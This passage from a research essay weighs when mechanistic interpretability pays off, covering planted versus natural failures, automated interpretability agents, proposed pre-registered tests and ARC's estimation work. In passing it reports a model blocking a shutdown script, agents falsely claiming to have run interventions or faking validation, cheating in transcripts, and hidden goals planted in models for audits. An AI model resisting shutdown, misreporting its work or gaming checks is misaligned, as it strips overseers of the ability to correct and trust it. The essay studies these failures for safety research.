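Reading the model's own words also worked in Google DeepMind's shutdown study. The model had blocked a shutdown script before finishing its tasks, which looked like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction had priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting. An explanation in terms of features or circuits might have added detail, but the team already had a likely cause and a test that supported it.

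Google DeepMind calls the study a first attempt on an easier problem. The model misbehaved repeatedly, wrote down its reasoning and responded to a clearer prompt. A model that schemed while avoiding detection might misbehave only rarely, leaving investigators few examples to learn from and no simple way to rerun the incident. The team hopes interpretability will help in such cases, but the study did not examine one.

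### Planted failures and natural ones

Much of the evidence against white-box tools comes from failures that researchers deliberately planted in models. The case that best supports the tools, Sonnet 4.5, involves a failure that arose by itself. Researchers disagree about which kind of failure is the better guide to future models.

The argument for planting a failure in a model is that somebody knows the right answer. Without that, nobody could say that three teams in four had succeeded, or compare 13 sets of tools. The usual objection is that a planted failure leaves traces that a natural one would not. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own models, citing Julian Minder and colleagues, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily read part of a model's activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of their kinds of model on little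 besides the secret, and white-box tools were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The advantage disappeared after they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

Planting failures in a model can make white-box tools look worse as well as better. If it only left traces that helped the tools, their losses on benchmarks would be even stronger evidence against them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only yes or no, and had damaged their ability to chat and explain themselves. The researchers retrained them on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. The more general ability a model regained, the better the logit lens tended to become at revealing its rule. A second set of 19 models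 showed a similar pattern.

They then trained 163 models with a bias in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor look for it. All three white-box tools helped the auditor with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it do worse with a bias about age. Without white-box tools, the auditor's success correlated at 0.79 with how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. So a benchmark can favour white-box tools or simpler methods, depending on which failure its makers choose and how often the models' written reasoning mentions it.

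Researchers don't agree on how to make planted failures more realistic either. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in ordinary chat, as Cywiński and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues found that this made a model's written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons they ran, and advise against it unless there is another reason for it. They prefer to average the altered model's weights with the original's. In one of their models, keeping 80 per cent of the alteration left the bias as strong as before and restored some of the lost ability. They also warn that their measures of realism are only proxies, which people could optimise too far.

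Google DeepMind is cautious about planted failures and prefers to study ordinary models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) offers a compromise by using models that withhold politically sensitive facts, such as how human rights groups describe the treatment of Falun Gong detainees. The researchers didn't plant the secrecy, and they can check the answers against public sources. These models are better for testing whether a method can find suppressed facts than whether it can find hidden goals, which have no public record to check against.

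Natural failures are a biased sample that will contain few failures simple methods miss, because researchers mostly study the ones somebody has already noticed, usually from a model's behaviour. The most likely exceptions are failures that white-box tools found first, such as a model's unspoken awareness that it is being graded, but it is hard to check that the tools were right about these. Researchers who plant failures can avoid this bias by choosing behaviours that simple tests don't reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training for planting failures best imitates the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds. A tool would have much stronger support than any white-box method has now if it did well on several kinds of planted failure and then found a natural one that investigators could confirm by other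 means.

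## Whether the work should be done now or left for later

An explanation that will be useful one day is worth looking for now only if it will be ready in time, and if nobody could get it much more cheaply by starting later. A simple formula combines these conditions:

value of working now = *p* × *t* × (1 − *q*) × *V* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the result transfers to the models that matter, *t* is the chance that it arrives in time if it transfers, and *q* is the chance, given both, that later work would have produced it anyway. *V* is the value of having the result, and *c* is the cost of the work.

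Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.2, *t* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 of *V*, so *V* must exceed 25*c* for the work to be worth doing. If *q* is only 0.2, the benefit doubles to 0.08 of *V*, and *V* must exceed 12.5*c*. If *q* is 0.9, *V* must exceed 100*c*. Someone can therefore believe in a later payoff and still have good reason to wait.

The formula is crude because it assigns no value to late results or to work that only makes later researchers faster. It also leaves out the harm a result can do. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a claim that a model has no deception circuit, based on an analysis of only 30 per cent of its computations. If developers released a dangerous model because of that claim, *V* would be negative.

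The evidence on transfer suggests that *p* is higher for methods and general principles than for particular circuits or directions. The other terms depend on how fast AI develops and on who else will do the work.

### When the results have to be ready

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would expect research with frequent feedback to make faster progress for the same effort, because long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps. The team also thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and it particularly values work that would pay off by then. It considers these short timelines the most important to influence and among the easiest to study, since today's models would resemble the dangerous ones more closely.

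The sooner AGI arrives, the more likely a finding about today's models is to transfer to it, but the less likely the finding is to be ready in time. A later arrival also gives other people longer to produce the finding themselves. The case for starting now is strongest for projects that can finish within a few years, and for projects so long that they would finish too late if delayed, even if AGI is far off.

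Ambitious interpretability would have to be a long project. Barez and colleagues expect it to have an impact in the long term, and pragmatic interpretability in the short term. But they also rate ambitious interpretability as more robust to a deceptive model, so it may have the higher *V* despite its lower *t*. Both ratings are judgements, not measurements. A reader who defended *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought the work could still be ready in time, partly because AGI may be more than a few years away and partly because AI may do much of the research. Developers could also raise *t* by slowing the growth of capabilities, as Dario Amodei asked them to in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

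A team at Google DeepMind thinks it is usually better to wait until models are more capable before studying a problem if the best available proxy tasks are very limited. Its example is detecting deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

Evaluation awareness shows what researchers can gain by waiting. According to the team, people had theorised about it for many years, but before 2025 hardly anyone had observed a model acting on it. Once Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, researchers could test ways of suppressing it. Had they started years earlier, they would have had no suitable model to test on. But they could respond quickly only because they already knew how to work with a model's internals. Researchers therefore lose less by waiting to study a problem if somebody keeps those skills and tools in use.

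### A few large successes

So far *V* has been a single number, but the value of research varies enormously between projects. Suppose that, of 100 results that transfer and arrive in time, 99 are worth nothing and one is worth 5,000*c*. The average is still 50*c*, twice the threshold in the first example. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Leo Gao seems to mean something like this when he describes research as making "big bets with big payoffs".

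Google DeepMind's team raises the objection that undirected basic science may be more likely than practical work to produce the rare successes that matter most, and that its own time limits on exploration may cut these off. The team accepts that this might be true, but replies that the next researcher to choose a project already tends to favour curiosity-driven work.

Even if the rare successes are large, one more person adds less when many people are already exploring, because somebody else is more likely to make any given discovery, which raises *q* for the newcomer. This reply is sound if the team is right about what researchers prefer, but it would no longer apply if most of them took the team's advice.

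Heavy tails also make the case for present work hard to test. If one project in a hundred produces nearly all the value, we should expect a long run of disappointments whether or not a later project will succeed. The team says the hard part is knowing which ideas are great, not persevering with them. Other kinds of safety research may have heavy tails too, so the argument supports taking risks in general more than it supports interpretability in particular.

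### What AI agents can do in interpretability research

Automation has the largest effect on *q*. If AI agents will soon be able to explain models quickly and cheaply, people gain little by doing it slowly now. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments need only a model and computing power, and researchers can test many of the claims by changing the model and seeing what happens.

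Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, measured how well agents find features. They gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or medicine doses. For each concept, the agent had to pick the best of 131,072 SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It could write up to 64 test texts at a time and see which features they activated. For Portuguese, for example, it would need texts in Portuguese and English texts about Portuguese, to rule out features that respond to the topic rather than the language. The researchers then compared the agent's choice with a feature that experts had selected.

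| Measure | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence on relevant texts, where the expert's feature scores 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Telling relevant texts from similar or unrelated ones (0–100) | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Bringing the concept into the model's answers when turned up (0–100) | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The agents nearly matched the experts at finding a feature that detects the concept, but were much worse at finding one that steers the model. AxBench and the replies to it had already shown that these are often different features. The agents often misread their own measurements too. However, their ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with a general ranking of AI ability, so agents built on better models will probably close some of the gap.

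Other systems both find features and explain them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes one in which agents search for candidate features, propose competing explanations and test them with new prompts. Javier Ferrando was the first author of the 2024 study that found the features for known and unknown names, and the new system automates that kind of search.

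Circuits are harder to explain. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits whose workings were known because each model had been built to follow a short program. The circuits had fewer than two components on average, and the agents were told which components these were. For each one, an agent observed the component's activity, proposed what the component did, and wrote code to test the idea by intervening on the component. If the test failed, the agent tried another idea.

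The best agent sorted 79 per cent of components correctly into five categories, and the best at describing the whole task got 83 per cent right. Descriptions of individual components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses and went wrong later because their tests were incomplete or their code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a model trained in the ordinary way.

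Agents have also done well in other alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment on using a weak model to train a stronger one. Two of its researchers spent a week recovering 23 per cent of the performance that the strong model would otherwise have lost by learning from the weak one. After five more days, Claude agents had recovered 97 per cent, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating such research is already practical. But The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

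In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had found training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception in Gemma 2 2B, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. The comparison favours Claude, because it made over 150 attempts in one run and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the researchers' best.

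### Checking what the agents find

Chenhao Tan thought that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. He described agents that reported disabling parts of a model when their code had not done so. In one case, an agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list the agent had been given.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tests an automated checker that reruns the code as well as reading the report. The test covered 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and ten by people. Over 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80 per cent had claims, evidence or methods that didn't fit together. The checker found 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, plus 51 they had missed. The experts took 2.2 hours per piece. Versions that could not run the code agreed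 with the experts only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with over 80 per cent for the full version. Three members of the research team served as the experts, and only one checked each piece, so the human standard was itself rather weak.

A checker can confirm that an experiment ran as described, but the explanation may still be wrong. One obvious test is whether an agent reaches the same explanation as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on six circuit analyses from published papers, and their agent looked competitive with the experts. They then found several reasons to distrust the result:

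- The model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to have memorised at least one of the published answers, and it could guess others from superficial clues.
- Giving the same model a fixed set of experimental results to interpret in one go worked about as well as letting it design its own experiments.
- Some of the human answers were doubtful. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but across 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time.

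Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a human-supplied answer and is based on whether components are functionally interchangeable. They present it as a first step that doesn't solve all these problems.

Errors also matter more when one system does all the work. A model that misunderstands one type of feature may mislabel every feature of that type, whereas separate human researchers would be less likely to share the mistake. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5 per cent, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged. They also suggest planting misleading features to see whether the system is fooled. Agents may also cheat. In its August study, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts and warned that cheating by future models might be harder to catch.

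### Replaceable work and preparatory work

Some people conclude from this that present work is replaceable, while others conclude the opposite. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 forecast, gave a 66 per cent probability that AI would take over open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new approaches, between 2027 and 2030. It assumed that the work requires AI that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a May 2026 post, ranked interpretability second of ten fields and gave it full marks for how easily people can check results. That score seems too generous, because it is easy to see whether steering has changed an answer but much harder to see whether an explanation is right.

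If the forecast is roughly correct, *q* is high for anything agents will soon do well. Somebody who spends 2026 labelling one model's features by hand may produce something that agents could produce in an afternoon by the time anyone needs it. Automation would also produce results sooner, which raises *t*, but that gives people little reason to do the same work now.

The opposite conclusion is that agents will need concepts, methods and standards that people have to build first. Anthropic's August study offers some support, because Claude mostly took methods from the research literature and improved them over many attempts. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of its proposals used one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude produced cleaner training examples by steering the model's activations, a technique from earlier research on model internals. The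 automated work therefore drew on that research, although steering a model requires little explanation of how it works.

The proposal in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* also depends on preparation. One agent would develop an interpretability method without seeing the tasks used to test it. A second agent would then do those tasks with and without the method, and the first would earn a reward if the method improved accuracy or saved computing power. The tasks must take a lot of effort to solve from behaviour alone but little to check. According to the post, about 25 should be enough, but somebody has to choose them. The post warns against using a language model as the judge, because the process could exploit the judge's biases.

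Even then, the agents might not produce understanding. The post gives only a 5 per cent chance of full understanding. It gives a 25 per cent chance that the result is a collection of separate tools with no systematic insight, and a 15 per cent chance that methods that don't use interpretability do better on every task. It also doubts that methods developed on short inputs would reveal a model scheming towards a long-term goal, which is one of the things safety researchers most want to find.

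*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on making AI more capable will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capability gains are easier to measure. The author, who spent about a week on the question and calls the forecasting model highly uncertain, therefore wants people to start building benchmarks, model organisms and tools for automated safety research. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes one such programme, in which a doctor or other expert would question a model, get an explanation in familiar terms and ask for a correction, while automated tools worked on the model's internals.

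The two conclusions mostly concern different kinds of work. Agents are already fairly good at searching for features and testing simple hypotheses, so *q* is probably high for catalogues of features and circuits in present models. It is probably lower for reliable tests of an explanation, models whose workings are known in advance, and new ideas about what to look for. Readers of the May 2026 post thought that truly new concepts would still need people, though such predictions about AI have often become outdated quickly. Circuits explained by hand could serve as test questions, but Haklay and colleagues' results show that published ones make poor tests if agents have memorised them or the answers are wrong. The preparation argument therefore supports work on evaluation more than it supports explaining more circuits one by one.

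### What the work displaces

The cost *c* includes whatever else the same people and money could have achieved. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far too few researchers to pursue all its promising directions, so a year spent on circuits takes time away from other promising work. Barez and colleagues warn that heavy investment in interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards and safety training that would protect people sooner.

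Mechanistic methods need more computing as models grow. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that help trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours on one specialised chip) for a model with 9 billion parameters. They call scaling this to frontier models intractable. That may be true of detailed circuit analysis, but not of every tool, since Anthropic already uses SAE features in its audits of frontier models. For a large developer, the effort of fitting a complicated method into its systems may matter more than the price of the chips. Google DeepMind's team says that each extra layer of complexity brings more code and more places for bugs, and that nobody will use a tool that is too complicated. When the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, it began with the model's written reasoning, partly because white-box methods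 took a lot of resources to apply.

Critics of the present balance disagree about what people should do instead of interpretability. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that if time is too short for the real research, people should try to secure more time, and encouraged the next interpretability researcher to consider policy and activism first. By contrast, the commenter who had cited Newton and Darwin thought that interpretability and agent foundations, a theoretical study of how intelligent agents reason, were almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good. He wasn't sure whether most of the rest helped, did harm or made no difference. If he is right, moving people out of interpretability could make things worse. Another commenter replied that the other work might backfire, as almost any action might, but that overall it substantially reduces risk.

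Barez and colleagues recommend spreading investment across several kinds of safety work. Before any large investment in interpretability, they want funders to estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money.

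## What evidence could confirm or refute a later payoff

Nobody can refute the claim that mechanistic explanations will pay off later unless it comes with a date. If a research programme produces nothing useful this year, its supporters can say that the benefit is still to come, and they can say so again next year. A few people have offered dates. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and a reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought a project should count as promising if it could lead somewhere in ten years. But nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell when a tool has detected most of them, and "somewhere" could mean almost anything. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make falsifiable, reproducible claims, and the claim of a later payoff should meet the same standard.

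### How little a missing fix proves

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Let *D* be the defender's view that explanations will pay off later, and *S* the sceptic's view that they won't. After some evidence *E*, the probability that the defender is right is

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*)]

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the defender and the sceptic of a later payoff are equally likely to be right, and no payoff has appeared yet. The defender expected a wait and gave this outcome a probability of 70 per cent. The sceptic gave it 95 per cent, allowing for a lucky success. (These figures are illustrations, not estimates.) The probability that the defender is right falls from 50 per cent to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42 per cent, a drop of only eight points after years without a payoff.

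The defender can avoid even that loss by predicting a later payoff. If both sides give a 95 per cent chance of no payoff by now, the absence of one leaves the probability at 50 per cent. But a payoff by now wouldn't favour the defender either, because both sides gave it the same 5 per cent chance.

A test with a date is much more informative. Suppose researchers promise to predict how a model due next year will fail, and both sides agree how to score the predictions. The defender puts the chance of success at 60 per cent and the sceptic puts it at 15 per cent. If the probability that the defender is right starts at 50 per cent, success raises it to 80 per cent and failure lowers it to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.85), or 32 per cent. One failed test provides about as much evidence against the defender as two and a half separate disappointments of the vaguer kind.

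The test is informative because the two forecasts are far apart, so both sides should write theirs down before anyone pays for the experiment. If the written forecasts turn out to be close, the experiment can't settle the disagreement.

### A test for each route

Transfer, better training choices and detection need separate tests because any one could succeed while the others fail. The margins below are suggestions that the two sides could change before the tests start, but not afterwards.

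| | Transfer | Training | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a new model's failures from explanations of the old one | Choose a training change that reduces a known failure | Find hidden flaws in unfamiliar models |
| Baseline | Forecasters who have studied only the old model's behaviour | The same kind of team with a report on behaviour | Auditors with the best black-box tools |
| Budget | Equal hours and computing, including the cost of the explanations | Equal training runs, plus equal spending on the two reports | Equal hours, computing and number of queries |
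| Success | Forecast error at least 10 per cent lower | At least 10 points more of the failure removed, on unseen tests and a larger model | At least 15 points more flaws found, with no more false alarms |
| Failure | A smaller advantage or none | A smaller advantage or none | A smaller advantage or none |

A small advantage counts as a failure because the test measures practical value. Researchers should still publish the result, since a real but small effect could grow as the tools improve.

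### Predicting the next model

For the transfer test, researchers would lodge their predictions before the new model's release, each with a probability. A standard way to score them is the Brier score:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to prediction *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

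The features for known and unknown names suggest a prediction worth registering, that training a new model to admit ignorance should help less with names it recognises but knows little about. Someone who had read only the old model's answers might predict this too, so the test needs a second group of forecasters.

Trott's work offers an easier prediction to test. According to the curve he fitted to four sizes of Pythia model, strong previous-token heads appear between 512 and 2,000 training steps. A researcher could register that range for a larger Pythia model before examining it. Trott fitted the curve after seeing all four sizes, so it doesn't yet forecast new results. A correct forecast would show that the timing of a mechanism transfers to a larger model, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent a failure, so the score should depend mainly on predictions about behaviour.

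The forecasters also have to say in advance which models count as successors. Trott defines a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and points out that researchers have no clear principle for choosing a representative sample of models. Without an agreed list, a defender can excuse any failed prediction by saying the new model is a different kind. The predictions must specify the range of prompts they cover, because a circuit can fail in the same model when someone rewords its task.

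The published study closest to this design is Shire and Kim's test of old probes on real later releases. But the later models already existed when they ran it, nobody registered a forecast, and a probe can transfer without anyone understanding the mechanism it reads.

### Choosing a training change

Much of the training test already exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the August study in which Claude found training fixes for ten kinds of failure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip. It then made repeated attempts to raise the scores on safety benchmarks. The team checked the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers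 had up to eight hours each to develop methods.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents human ideas as a starting direction, which didn't improve the agents' results. A similar experiment could test mechanistic explanations by giving agents an explanation instead. Agents suit this kind of experiment because researchers can run the same agent many times with and without the explanation, whereas a human team can't forget what it has read.

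Three groups of agents would be better than two. One would get an explanation of the failure in an older model, the second a behavioural report on the same failure that took as many resources to produce, and the third a plausible explanation that the researchers knew to be false. If the false explanation helped as much as the true one, the benefit probably came from prompting the agents to try more varied ideas. Assigning agents to groups at random would also meet both conditions of the two-part test for training choices. The explanation would come before the choice, and the behavioural group would show what agents choose without the explanation.

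The explanation has to come from an older model than the one the agents train. Otherwise the experiment tests only whether explanations are useful now.

Ten failures may be too few. If the advantage of having an explanation has a standard deviation of 15 points across failures, the average over ten failures has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. Chance could then easily produce an average advantage of five points. Scores also need room to improve. For at least one failure in the August study, Claude came so close to a perfect score that no explanation could have added much.

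A negative result would also have a limited scope, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, partly so that agents could tell whether a fix worked. Defenders of a later payoff expect explanations to matter most where no good benchmark exists. A fair test would therefore include some failures that the agents could not measure while choosing and that the researchers revealed only at the end.

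### Auditing without readable reasoning

In the detection test, auditors would examine a mix of flawed and sound models without knowing which were which. Some auditors would have access to weights and activations, and others only to the models' inputs and outputs. The people scoring the reports wouldn't know which kind of access each auditor had.

The organisers would repeat the audits under three conditions. In the first, auditors could read the model's reasoning. In the second, they could not. In the third, they could read it, but the organisers would have checked beforehand that it contained no useful sign of the flaw. Defenders predict that internal access will become valuable when written reasoning stops being informative. If internal access helped only when the reasoning was hidden or uninformative, developers could treat interpretability as insurance against losing that source of evidence.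 If it didn't help even then, the case for using interpretability to detect flaws would be much weaker, since these are the conditions that should favour it most.

Including a group limited to simple probes would show whether explanations add anything beyond access alone. To test a *later* payoff, the auditors would also have to finalize their tools and explanations before anyone trained the models. They could fit the tools to each new model by a procedure written down in advance, but couldn't invent a new tool after seeing that model.

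The benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues comes closest to providing this evidence, because it gave the same AI investigator different tools. But the investigator could make several guesses without penalty, and the benchmark mainly compared tools rather than models with and without readable reasoning. The 2025 auditing game was too small to compare kinds of access.

Such a test would need about 170 independent audits in each group to distinguish a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 35 per cent by the usual statistical standards. Sixteen audits of one model don't count as sixteen independent audits, because they all concern the same flaw. Running hundreds of audits would be very expensive with human auditors but is realistic with AI ones, provided they are good enough to use the tools.

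### Gao's measures

Tests on future models take years, so funders will want earlier measures of progress. Such a measure is useful only if better scores on it make a practical payoff more likely, as Google DeepMind's team learned from its work on sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions.

Leo Gao's two measures test whether a model still performs well when researchers rely on an explanation of one of its features or circuits. For circuits, the strict version of this test is causal scrubbing. If an explanation implies that two inputs should be interchangeable at some point in the circuit, researchers swap in the activations from one while the model processes the other. If the explanation is correct, performance shouldn't fall.

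Because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, researchers use weaker ones. A common one replaces all activity outside a circuit with its average. If the average comes from the task's own prompts, it still contains information that those prompts share. Gao's team instead takes the average over general training text, which removes more of that information and makes the test harder to pass. This test is still weaker than causal scrubbing.

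A field that scores zero could be making slow progress or none. The weaker measures can show progress, but Gao expects researchers to find flaws in each one and replace it. That is normal in science, but it means a field could report progress indefinitely as its measures change. Researchers could guard against this by scoring old methods on each new measure and by naming a target in advance. Gao thinks an interpretable GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, is within reach. A reasonable target would be a score clearly above zero on one of the strictest measures, for a model of that size, by a stated year.

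Gao also points out that researchers have little reason to adopt stricter tests, because a better result can then look no more impressive than an older one. Gao wants the field to reward rigour more. The post gives no evidence, however, that explanations with higher scores are more useful. A high score would support the claim that researchers can find correct explanations, but it would not test the claims about transfer and better decisions.

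### Sparse circuits

The best results on the circuit measure come from models that Gao's team trained to be easier to understand. The team forced most of the weights to zero, so that each part of the network connects to few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares these models with ordinary dense ones that predict text about equally well. For a set of simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Performance on a task fell severely when the team disabled only the few parts in its circuit, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

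A July follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanations. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70m, which served as a control. A weight can still belong to several circuits and contribute something different to each.

These results show that training can make a network much easier to explain. Their practical value depends on either using sparse models directly or carrying the explanations over to dense ones. The follow-up takes the second approach and treats sparse models as a place to develop methods until researchers can divide a dense model's weights into interpretable pieces. Unlike most claims of a later payoff, this one states a condition that must be met first, but it doesn't say when that might happen.

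Gao's team has a partial answer in "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. The team trains the sparse model together with its bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. Evidence of later value would be stronger if researchers found a circuit through a bridge and used it to predict a failure of the dense model on prompts they hadn't tried. Making circuits even smaller on the same simple tasks would give funders much less evidence.

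### Tiny models that nobody can fully explain

*AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. It has not reached that level of understanding for one with 432, despite substantial effort.

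ARC has an unusually strict standard for explanations. It wants a calculation that estimates a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on examples, and it calls this a mechanistic estimate. The baseline is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting its mistakes. Researchers can compare the errors in the two estimates when both methods use the same amount of computing.

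The simplest worked example is a ten-parameter model whose task is to pick the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. By checking the signs and relative sizes of the weights, ARC's researchers showed that the model switches its answer almost exactly where the two numbers are equal. Its mistakes come from the thin slice of inputs between its switching line and the true one, about 1 input in 13,000. Estimating that error rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

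ARC also asks whether such an explanation is complete, using what it calls surprise accounting. Each fact that the researchers had to check, and could not have expected, costs some bits of surprise:

- 14 bits for the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four
- 4 bits for comparing two coefficients in each of four regions
- 22 bits for finding two coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048, in each of two regions

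The total is about 40 bits. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it, and ARC thinks 40 plausibly meets that standard.

The 432-parameter model finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest with one recent number left out. They used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. This is good interpretability work by ordinary standards, but they couldn't calculate the trained model's accuracy from their explanation, because most of the remaining neurons have denser connections and the errors in their approximations build up. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match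 sampling at estimating this model's accuracy.

Readers who took up the challenge have since described more of the circuit. One of them was asked in reply whether the description could be used to estimate accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed by running the model.

### What ARC has learned since January

In May, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported progress on a different problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers, with random, untrained weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best methods beat sampling across a wide range of computing amounts, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They were often slower in practice because nobody had optimised the code. They did particularly well on rare events. With about as much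 computing as *N* samples would take, they sometimes estimated a probability 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 per cent.

The methods rely on random weights. Training creates the kind of structure they don't account for, and Alignment Research Center researchers say that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. So the work made progress, but not on the 432-parameter model.

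ARC then tested its approach in a public contest, run with the platform AIcrowd. Contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations, using sampling, mechanistic methods or both. The rules called for a final ranking on networks that no contestant had seen, which is a good model for the three tests above.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The networks had 32 layers, and ARC's methods get worse with depth. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's summary, cites another entrant's measurements, in which the gain from one of ARC's methods fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to make mechanistic methods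 more competitive.

A critic could call this moving the goalposts. In ARC's defence, its theory had predicted an advantage only for networks that are wide enough for their depth, and Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) had said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they expected to change the setup. But they had not said which result would count against the approach. A win in the second phase would therefore support the approach for wide networks but would not overturn the first phase's result for deep ones.

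ARC's theoretical claims are easier to refute because, unlike most claims in ambitious interpretability, they are precise enough to disprove with a counterexample. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any computation on random inputs, some mechanistic estimate does at least as well as sampling. A stronger version held that some estimate always does better by a specified amount. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported this improvement for several kinds of problem and a counterexample showing that it isn't always possible. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The weaker principle has not been refuted.

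*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), attributes most of the group's unusually fast progress in 2025 to choosing the concrete goal of beating sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes how this work might become useful. Researchers would monitor a model's training for new structure, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They would not have to wait for a catastrophic failure to turn up in a test. But the first step is still unsolved even for small networks, and training against the estimate could make it unreliable, as can happen when a model is trained against a probe.

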